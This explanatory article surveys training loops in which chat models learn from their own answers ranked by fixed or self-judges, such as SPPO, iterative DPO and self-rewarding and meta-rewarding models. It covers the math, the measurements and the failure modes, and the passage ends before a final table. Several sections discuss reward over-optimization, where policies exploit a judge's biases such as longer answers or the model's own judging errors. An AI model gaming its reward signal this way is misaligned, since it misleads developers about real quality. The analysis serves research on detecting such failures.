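# Training chat models only on their own answers: how far self-improvement loops go, and how they fail

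## How a chat model is trained on its own answers

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained further to answer people's requests. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict text from a very large corpus. They then usually train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and after that adjust it according to judgments of which of two answers is better. People can supply both the examples and the judgments, but their work is slow and expensive, and it may stop being useful once a model answers about as well as they do.

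One family of methods trains a chat model on its own answers. The model answers each prompt several times, a judge ranks the answers, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model then repeats the process. Researchers disagree about how long this loop can keep improving a model and about what it damages along the way.

### One round, step by step

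In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran loops with several training rules, including their own, SPPO, using the same data steps for each. They mainly started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. In this setting, the model being trained is called the "policy" because it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, such as a request for help with a wine stain on a wool jumper.

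The policy first writes five responses. Sampling is random, so they differ: one may suggest cold water and vinegar, another a hot wash that would shrink the jumper. A separate model, PairRM, then compares the responses two at a time and outputs a number for how much better one is than the other. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on human preference data. Each response's score is its average over these comparisons. If the five scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2, the loop keeps the top and bottom responses as a preference pair, marking the first as better and the second as worse, and drops the other three. If PairRM ranked the hot wash first, nothing later in the round would catch the mistake.

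Wu and colleagues did this for about 20,000 prompts, trained the policy on the resulting pairs, and repeated the process with the new policy on the next 20,000, using up their 60,000 prompts in three rounds. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, sampled four responses per prompt instead of five, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, discarded pairs whose two scores were equal. In each study, every round's training data come from the current policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) therefore classes the procedure as on-policy, in contrast to training on responses collected beforehand.

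### The objective and its optimum

A policy that did nothing but chase the judge's score could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

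Here $x$ is a prompt from the prompt set $D$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives that response. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. To compute it, we sample responses from the new policy and average the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

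Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps answers varied by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. Both reasons matter when the procedure is repeated.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

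The best new policy $\pi^{*}$ is the old policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one.

As a toy example, suppose the old policy gives a mediocre answer with probability 90% and a good one with probability 10%, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The good answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and after rescaling its probability is 45%. If this new policy becomes the reference and the rewards stay the same, the good answer's probability rises to 86% after a second round and 98% after a third. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ produce exactly the same policy as a single round with $\beta$ one third as large. So a loop that resets its reference each round, as Wu and colleagues did, limits how far the policy moves within a round but sets no fixed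 limit on its total distance from the original model.

The formula only reweights responses that the old policy could already produce, so a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability. In practice, the main limit is sampling, because a judge cannot reward an answer that never appears among the five sampled answers.

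### From the optimum to a training loss

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is Rafailov and colleagues' way around this. They turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from preference pairs alone:

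$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the average is over all the pairs. Each fraction is a response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. Both fractions therefore start at one, which makes the initial loss $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss only to about 0.63, so widening the gap further still reduces the loss. Training gives the most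 weight to pairs that the policy's own implied reward ranks in the wrong order.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall while the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw this happen on grade-school mathematics problems. When they added a term that directly raises the winner's probability, accuracy after one round was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs.

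The other feature is the Bradley-Terry assumption that every response has a single score. PairRM can violate this assumption by rating A above B, B above C and C above A. Wu and colleagues designed SPPO partly for such cases. With a judge like PairRM, the optimum above describes an idealized loop, and it is less clear what a real loop converges to.

### What "only its own outputs" leaves out

"Self-improvement" can involve more outside help than the term suggests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it to allow teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers, as long as no person has to step in while the loop runs. This definition is reasonable for engineers who want automation, but poorly suited to working out where an improvement came from. For that, it helps to distinguish four things: who writes the responses, who judges them, who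 writes the prompts, and what trained the starting model.

Three training loops from 2024 scored the model's answers in different ways. Wu and colleagues used a fixed judge, a separate model that stays the same throughout training. Yuan and colleagues used a self-judge, in which the model being trained awards each of its own responses up to five points according to written criteria. Pang and colleagues used a verifiable reward, which compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer.

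| Ingredient | Fixed judge (Wu and colleagues) | Self-judge (Yuan and colleagues) | Verifiable reward (Pang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Own | Own | Own, plus one human-written solution per problem |
| Judge | Outside: PairRM | Own, after training on human rankings | Outside: known answers |
| Prompts | Outside: the UltraFeedback collection | Outside: Llama 2-Chat wrote them, with human examples to copy | Outside: about 7,500 problems from a public dataset |
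| Starting model | A finished chat model | A pretrained model plus 3,200 human-written answers | A finished chat model |

Every column includes some outside material, even the self-judge loop, despite its name. Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model wrote the gradings itself, but they kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The exception in the verifiable-reward column is a human solution, which Pang and colleagues added because the model might produce no correct solution to some problems, and every problem needed a possible winner.

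Outside information also enters in a fifth way, not through the training data but through decisions about when to stop training and which settings to keep. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare successive checkpoints. Wu and colleagues chose their settings using PairRM's evaluations on held-out prompts, and Pang and colleagues picked checkpoints by accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems.

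A model can also judge its own answers without writing verdicts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, uses the log-probability of a response under the current policy as the reward. Putting that reward into the optimum above yields the old policy raised to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescaled, which shifts probability toward answers the model already found likely.

In a DPO loop with five responses per prompt, the outside judge, PairRM, only picks a winner and a loser for each prompt. There are 20 possible choices, so each pair carries at most a little over four bits of information from the judge, or about 32 kilobytes over 60,000 prompts. PairRM never supplies text that the policy could copy. But a few bits applied to the right choices can change behaviour a great deal, so the small total doesn't show whether the gain comes from the judge or the model.

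### Measures of progress

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so most studies of these loops report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference model's. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses an early version of GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge. A score of 50% therefore means that, in the judge's view, the trained model matched a model from 2023. With 805 prompts, the standard error can reach about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than some of the round-to-round changes that studies report.

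Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so a loop can raise a model's scores by making its answers longer, even if no one intends it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate to try to remove this effect. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for a length difference of zero. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

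Controlling for answer length can change which model ranks higher. In the figures that Wu and colleagues collected, a 7-billion-parameter model had a raw win rate of 30.2% after three rounds of iterative DPO with PairRM as judge, slightly above the 29.1% of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. After length control, the small model had 26.4% and Claude 3 Opus 40.5%. The correction can also reverse a trend. When Wu and colleagues ran a loop with IPO, a relative of DPO, the raw win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4% between the first and second rounds, while the length-controlled rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1%. Average answer length rose from 1,693 to 2,660 characters between those rounds.

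A judge may reward a confident tone or tidy formatting as well as length, which is the only one of these biases that people know how to measure. If the training and test judges share a bias, the test will count answers that cater to it as progress. Yuan and colleagues raised this concern about their own results, because one language model supplied the rewards and another did much of the evaluation.

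Human ranking avoids the shared taste but usually uses a small sample. In Yuan and colleagues' human comparison, three of the authors judged each pair of answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which. With that many prompts, the standard error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a large improvement but too large to distinguish one good round from the next.

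Benchmarks with known answers measure a model's accuracy without relying on a judge's preferences. The most common one here is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and its results sometimes conflict with the judge's. In Wu and colleagues' plain DPO loop, the model kept improving as measured by PairRM while its GSM8K accuracy fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Such benchmarks test only some skills, so a model can get worse at writing letters and still solve the same math problems. Scores also depend on how many attempts the test allows. Before any loop training, Pang and colleagues' starting model got 55.6% of GSM8K right with one answer per problem, and 70.7% when they took the most frequent of 32 answers. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Comparing it with single-answer accuracy helps distinguish a model that has learned to solve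 new problems from one that has become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

### Origins

Training on a model's own successes reached language models through reasoning problems. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. On a commonsense test the model reached 72.5%, about level with a model thirty times its size that had learned to give the answers directly. Failed questions gave the model nothing to train on, so the loop stalled once it solved no new problems. The researchers therefore also showed the model the correct answer to each question it failed and had it reason backwards from that answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses this method as its main iterative baseline and notes that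 STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Later the same year two groups replaced other human contributions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 human-written tasks and had GPT-3 write about 52,000 new instructions and their answers. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training on the whole set still improved the model greatly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful answers. The model criticized and revised its own responses under a short list of written principles, and a model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of responses, which produced training data. The method still relied on hostile prompts written by crowdworkers and on human labels for helpfulness. In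 late 2023 Xu and colleagues combined these pieces into the form used today by proposing iterative DPO. With a fixed reward model and 20,000 prompts without answers, a second iteration raised their model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%.

### Four views

Wu and colleagues argue that an already capable chat model can improve round after round by training on its own answers, ranked by a small fixed judge, without any text from a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can judge its own answers and that its judging improves along with them, which would remove the limit imposed by a fixed judge. Others argue that these loops only make the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. The most pessimistic view is that repeatedly training a model on its own output degrades first its rare content and then its quality, unless information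 keeps coming in from outside.

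## The case for own answers ranked by a small fixed judge

The argument that a small fixed judge is enough starts from the idea that ranking answers is easier than writing them. Snorkel AI, a company that adapts models to business uses, argued in the notes to a chat model from early 2024 that building a scoring model takes less work than collecting good long answers by hand. It also argued that small specialized scorers can steer a larger model towards particular goals. The company chose a separate judge over having the model judge its own answers because, in its experience, most specialized business uses need a judge built with guidance from subject experts.

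The clearest case for the view is Wu and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). They stress that it works without additional supervision, such as responses or preferences, from GPT-4 or other stronger models. SPPO differs from iterative DPO in its goal and therefore in its loss.

### A game between two policies

DPO assumes that each response to a prompt has a score. SPPO starts instead from $\mathbb{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ on prompt $x$ in the judge's comparison. Averaging this over the responses of a policy gives a response's win rate against that policy, and averaging again gives the win rate of one policy against another. Wu and colleagues treat these win rates as the payoffs of a game. Two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is the win rate of the policy they picked, so the two payoffs always add up to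 one. The loop aims for the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathbb{P}(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)\big]$$

which does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. When both players use this policy the game is at a Nash equilibrium: neither can gain by switching, because no policy beats $\pi^{*}$ more than half the time.

An equilibrium exists even when the judge's preferences are circular. Suppose answer A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. No single answer is best, but no policy can beat one that gives each answer a third of the time. If PairRM prefers one response to all the others, though, the equilibrium policy, which is SPPO's formal goal, gives that response every time, because the game has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

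### From the game to a squared loss

To approach the equilibrium, Wu and colleagues use multiplicative weights, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to games in 1999. In each round, responses that do well against the current policy $\pi_t$ gain probability:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. The update is again the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with the win rate against the current policy as the reward and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The reward changes every round because the opponent does. If the policy in the circular example gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, C has a win rate of 70%, because it beats the most common answer, while A has 50% and B 30%. With $\eta=1$, one update moves the probabilities of A, B and C to about 59.5%, 16.2% and 24.2%. C keeps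 growing until it is common enough for B to gain probability, and the policy keeps circling.

Taking logarithms of the update gives the change that each response needs:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\log Z_t(x)$$

The normalizing term $Z_t(x)$ is as hard to compute here as it was for DPO. DPO removes it by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO replaces $\log Z_t(x)$ with $\eta/2$, which is exact when every response wins half its comparisons. Training then fits the policy $\pi_\theta$ to the resulting targets by least squares:

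$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\widehat{\mathbb{P}}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

The estimate $\widehat{\mathbb{P}}$ is a response's average win probability over the five samples for its prompt, counting a comparison with itself as one half. If the top response beats the other four with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its estimated win rate is 0.7. The SPPO loss gives the winner a positive target and the loser a negative one, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. A winner that becomes less probable moves away from its target, so the SPPO loss penalizes this change, while the DPO loss may not.

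In practice these targets are very large. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same recipe with $\eta$ set to 1,000. A winner with a win rate of 0.7 then has a target of 200, which would mean multiplying its probability by $e^{200}$. That is impossible for an ordinary answer. If an answer is 400 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text a model writes) and the policy gives each token a probability of 70%, the logarithm of the whole answer's probability is about −143, so it can rise by at most 143 before reaching its maximum of zero. Training therefore never reaches the target. It pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a force roughly proportional to how far each win rate is from one half, and the learning rate and stopping point determine how far the policy moves.

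### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove a convergence result for the average policy $\bar\pi_T$, which answers each prompt by picking one of the $T$ rounds at random and using that round's policy. If every round finds the exact solution of its training problem, and $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{P}(\pi\succ\bar\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac12+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

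The proof uses the known result that, over many rounds of multiplicative weights, no fixed response does much better against the sequence of policies than the policies do against themselves. Each policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so no response can win much more than half the time against the policies' average.

The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one developers release. In the circular example, when the steps are small, the average approaches one third for each answer while the individual policies drift further from it. The step size of 1,000 is also far from the theorem's shrinking one, and three rounds are very few. In the standard analysis, the challenger's win rate after $T$ rounds exceeds one half by at most $\sqrt{L/2T}$, where $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting policy gave the best response. With $L=143$, as for the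 400-token answer above, guaranteeing an edge below ten percentage points would take about 7,000 rounds. Real loops may converge much faster than this worst case, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

More important for the view as a whole, the equilibrium depends on the judge, because every probability in the proof comes from PairRM. If PairRM favours long answers, so does the equilibrium, and the theorem does not connect the equilibrium to the answers people would rate highest.

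### Three rounds of SPPO

The case for SPPO therefore depends on its experiments. Wu and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback and discarded the other models' responses that came with them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for SPPO and two rival loops that used the same prompts and judge, with average answer length in characters in parentheses.

| Loop and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
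|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% (1,676) | 24.79% (1,855) | 26.89% (2,019) | 28.53% (2,163) |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.92% (1,899) | 31.73% (1,962) | 35.15% (2,021) | 38.77% (2,066) |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% (1,676) | 23.81% (1,723) | 24.23% (2,028) | 22.30% (2,189) |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% (1,676) | 23.78% (1,693) | 21.08% (2,660) | 20.06% (2,760) |

SPPO improved both models in every round. Mistral gained 7.7 points in the first round, two thirds of its total improvement, then 2.1 and 1.6. The 1.6-point gain is about the size of the standard error of a single score, although comparing models on the same prompts removes some of that noise. Llama gained 8.8, 3.4 and 3.6 points, with no decline between the second and third rounds.

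Longer answers explain only part of this. Mistral's answers grew by 29%, and its win rate rose by 16.3 points, or 11.4 after length control. Llama's answers grew by only 9%, and its win rate rose by 17.3 points, or 15.9 after length control. The final Llama model also scored above Llama 3 70B Instruct, which is almost nine times its size and had a length-controlled win rate of 34.4%. These results, from a loop whose judge has 0.4 billion parameters, are the best evidence for using a small fixed judge.

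Chen and colleagues later evaluated the released SPPO models with a different GPT-4 Turbo setup as judge. Scores again rose every round, to 34.9% for Mistral and 44.8% for Llama. But the same Llama model's score differed by six points between the two evaluations, so the absolute figures depend substantially on the judging setup.

Results on other benchmarks are less consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, the Mistral model rose from 12.6 to 23.3 over the three rounds, while the Llama model fell after its first round, from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions on a ten-point scale, Llama slipped from 8.01 to 7.93. Its first-turn grades rose a little, so the whole decline came from follow-up questions, where its average fell from 7.73 to 7.49. Mistral's follow-up answers improved between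 rounds under the same procedure, so training on single prompts does not by itself explain Llama's decline.

Chen and colleagues call the 1.2-point drop on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts a "severe performance collapse", which is too strong. The more important result is that two rounds of training added seven points on AlpacaEval but nothing on either of the other tests.

### The same judge with other losses

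Wu and colleagues ran the two rival loops to compare losses, but their results also give reason for caution about the judge. Iterative DPO peaked in round 2, and by round 3 its GSM8K accuracy was almost ten points below the starting model's. SPPO doesn't appear to cause this drop. Using their own GSM8K setup, Chen and colleagues measured 42.8% for the starting model and 44.0% for the third-round SPPO model, and they found a similar small rise for Llama.

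IPO uses a squared loss to push the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed size. In the IPO loop, PairRM ranked each later round's answers above those of the round before, even though the length-controlled win rate fell and the average answer grew by more than 60%. A developer relying only on PairRM would have kept training and released the worst of the three models.

This result also makes it harder to say why SPPO works. Avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption can't fully explain it, because IPO also avoids that assumption and did worst. SPPO's separate targets for winner and loser seem a more likely cause, but comparing three complete methods can't isolate their effect.

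Tuning could matter as much as the loss. Before SPPO appeared, Snorkel AI had run nearly the same three-round loop with DPO, using the same Mistral model and PairRM as the judge. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 26.4%, about four points above the third round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO loop and only two points below SPPO. On MT-Bench it scored 7.58, against 7.59 for SPPO. SPPO's clearer advantage was in shorter answers, which averaged 2,163 characters in the third round, against 2,736 for the Snorkel model.

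### What a best-of-16 test can show

A judge's score can keep rising after it stops tracking quality, which researchers call over-optimization. To check for this, Wu and colleagues had their trained models write 16 answers to each test prompt and kept the one that PairRM ranked highest. The win rate improved, and they concluded that training had not over-optimized PairRM.

The test does rule out the worst case, that PairRM's rankings of the trained model's answers had become no better than random, because selecting answers by those rankings helped. Among 16 answers from the same policy, PairRM and the GPT-4 Turbo judge still tended to agree about which were better.

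However, that agreement covers only small shifts in the distribution of answers. Choosing the best of $n$ samples shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples. A round of training has no such limit. PairRM could be a good guide for the next small step even after many earlier steps have made the model worse in some way that neither judge measures.

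Snorkel AI reported the same kind of gain for its DPO model, whose raw win rate rose from 30.2% to 34.9% when PairRM selected among 16 answers. But in Wu and colleagues' run, DPO with PairRM lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy by almost ten points by round 3. These were separate runs, so they don't prove that one model had both the gain and the loss, but they give little reason to treat a best-of-16 gain as evidence that training did no harm. Snorkel AI warned that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favours long answers and that PairRM may do the same. If both judges share that bias, picking the longest of 16 answers would also raise the win rate. A stronger check would track human ratings, or accuracy on tasks with known answers, from round to round.

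### The outside judgment in PairRM

PairRM is a small but fairly accurate judge. LLM-Blender, the project that built it, measured how often it agreed with people about answers to MT-Bench questions. It agreed 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for a random choice. On a different set of comparisons, PairRM came within three points of GPT-4 overall, but on programming it scored 58% to GPT-4's 69%. This helps to explain how a model with 0.4 billion parameters could train one with eight billion. Comparing two finished answers is a much narrower job than writing them, and a small model can do it many times with little compute. Five answers per prompt allow ten pairings, so 60,000 prompts give 600,000 comparisons.

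PairRM's accuracy comes from a great deal of outside judgment. LLM-Blender lists six training datasets, including people's comparisons of summaries, of answers based on web searches and of chatbot replies. The paper describes all six as human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback. Wu and colleagues took their prompts from the same collection. Their statement that SPPO needs no additional supervision from GPT-4 is accurate for the loop itself, but PairRM had already been trained partly on GPT-4's ratings.

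SPPO shows that a small judge can pass on much of what people and GPT-4 prefer, but it doesn't show that a model can improve without their preferences. This limit may not matter to a developer, since PairRM is free to download and somebody else has already paid for the labels.

PairRM is also poorly suited to growing answers because it accepts at most 412 tokens of each candidate, or very roughly 1,650 characters of English. The third-round IPO model's test answers averaged 2,760 characters. If its training answers were similarly long, PairRM would have ranked them without at least their last third, and a rambling or mistaken ending would not have affected their ranking.

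### Later versions and the number of rounds

Chen and colleagues found another weakness in PairRM that affects SPPO in particular. They used a separate text-comparison model to measure how similar in meaning the winner and loser of each pair were. A judge should give nearly identical answers win probabilities close to one half, but PairRM often gave extreme ones even when the similarity was above 0.9. DPO as these loops use it takes only the order of the two answers from the judge. SPPO also uses the size of the win rate, so an extreme win probability that is only noise produces a large update in an arbitrary direction.

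Their version, S-SPPO, shrinks each target according to the similarity $S$ of the two answers:

$$\widehat{\mathbb{P}}_c=\frac12+(1-S)\Big(\widehat{\mathbb{P}}-\frac12\Big)$$

A winner with a win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the loser gets a corrected win rate of only 0.52. The correction never changes which answer wins, so an error in the similarity score can weaken a useful training signal but can't reverse it. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winner and loser to stop them from merging.

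With the same starting models, prompts and judge, S-SPPO reached length-controlled win rates of 30.84% for Mistral and 40.95% for Llama after three rounds, both a little over two points above SPPO. Llama's raw win rate rose by much more, 6.7 points, but the S-SPPO answers were also about 11% longer. The declines on the other tests disappeared. Llama's MT-Bench average rose from 8.03 to 8.22 across the rounds, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 30.0 to 31.5. That final Arena-Hard score is only half a point above what plain SPPO reached after one round, so on this benchmark S-SPPO makes later rounds less harmful but not very productive. It also adds a second outside model to the loop, though one with only about 23 million parameters.

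Other researchers have changed the game. Among the 2025 methods that Chen and colleagues list, Magnetic Preference Optimization aims to make the final policy converge, rather than the average policy, which would close one of the gaps between SPPO's theorem and how SPPO is used. Stackelberg learning from human feedback turns the simultaneous game into a sequential one. However well these methods converge, the equilibrium they reach still depends on the chosen judge.

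S-SPPO stopped after three rounds, as SPPO and the Snorkel model had. The prompts were a tighter constraint than computing time, since both groups divided them into three parts and used each part once. Chen and colleagues report that one round of SPPO on Llama-3-8B took about 66 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, mostly to generate and rank answers, so ten rounds would take about eleven hours. For SPPO and S-SPPO, claims that this kind of loop improves a model round after round rest on three rounds, and for Mistral the first round produced most of the improvement.

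## The case for a model that judges its own answers

PairRM was no better a judge in the third round of SPPO than in the first. Yuan and colleagues regard this as the weakness of every fixed judge. Human preferences limit what a reward model can learn, and it stops learning once its developers freeze it, while the policy keeps improving. At some point the reward model can no longer distinguish the policy's good answers from its better ones.

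Their alternative treats judging as one more request to a chat model. The model is given a question, an answer and some criteria, and it responds with a verdict. If a round of training makes the model better at following instructions in general, its verdicts should improve too, which should give better preference pairs for the next round. This raises the cap only if judging improves during the loop and that improvement is what makes the answers better.

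### Five points per answer

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every prompt and graded them by adding up points. A response earned one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point was for a clear, well-organized answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth was for an expert answer that fitted the question closely and contained nothing superfluous. The model wrote a short justification and then the total. Because a model can grade the same text differently each time, they averaged three gradings per response. They used the responses with the highest and lowest averages as the DPO pair.

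The wording of these instructions greatly affected how well the model judged. Before it had seen any grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to pick one. Discovering this difference required human rankings, so the self-judge's accuracy depended partly on people even before the first round began.

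The starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.94%. It rose to 15.38% after one round of self-training and 20.44% after two, so the second round added almost as much as the first. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the first-round model beat the starting model on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The second-round model beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The remaining prompts were ties.

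These are raw win rates, and the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. In Wu and colleagues' IPO loop, the length-controlled win rate fell as answers grew by a similar amount. Some of the gain in Yuan and colleagues' loop may therefore reflect length alone, as they acknowledge. Their loop also had outside help, because the new prompts came from a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which its developers had trained using more than a million human annotations.

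The gain depended on including a worse answer in each pair. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the supervised training data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%. One plausible reason is that many ordinary answers get a perfect score on a five-point scale, so imitating them teaches the model little. A pair at least trains the model away from an answer the judge considered worse.

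### Evidence that judging improved

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on answers that people had ranked. Before training on grading examples, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs as people did. Training on those examples raised agreement to 78.7%, one round of self-training raised it to 80.4%, and a second raised it to 81.7%. The judge improved in both rounds without new grading examples, as the argument for transfer predicts.

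The gains are also small. The loop added three points, compared with 13.6 from training on gradings that matched human rankings. The test set had 531 graded answers, with an average of 2.85 per prompt, so there were roughly 500 pairs and the standard error was nearly two points. Another measure, how often the answers that received a perfect score were also the ones people ranked highest, rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

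The loop stopped before the most accurate judge, at 81.7%, could grade any training data. Only the second round used an improved judge, which was 1.7 points more accurate than the original. The reported win rates can't separate the effect of a better judge from the effect of a second round. A direct test of the view would repeat that round with the original judge frozen and compare the two policies.

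### A judge for the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) objects that this loop trains the model only to answer. Any improvement in judging is a side effect, and the loop may soon stall or the model may start to exploit the judge's errors. The paper proposes giving one model three roles. As actor, it writes seven responses to a prompt. As judge, it grades each response eleven times on the same five-point scale. As meta-judge, it compares two gradings of the same response and decides which applies the criteria more accurately.

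To train the judge, the researchers took the response whose eleven grades varied most, since the model's judgement of it was the most uncertain. The meta-judge compared the gradings of that response two at a time, in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. Wins from the favoured position also counted for less, so if the first position won 60% of the comparisons, a win from first position counted 0.4 and a win from second position 0.6. The researchers then fitted a rating to each grading, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made a preference pair from the gradings with the highest and lowest ratings. They used DPO to train the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

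A separate rule controlled length. The winner was the shortest response among those with scores close to the best, and the loser was the longest among those with scores close to the worst. A parameter $\rho$ set how close the scores had to be. With a best score of 5, a worst of 3 and $\rho=0.4$, the winner came from the responses above 4.2 and the loser from those below 3.8. The researchers adjusted $\rho$ by hand from round to round, so the loop depended on outside decisions here too.

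The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a length-controlled win rate of 22.92%. Fine-tuning it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples raised this to 25.47% before the first round. The table compares the full method with a loop that had the length rule but no meta-judge.

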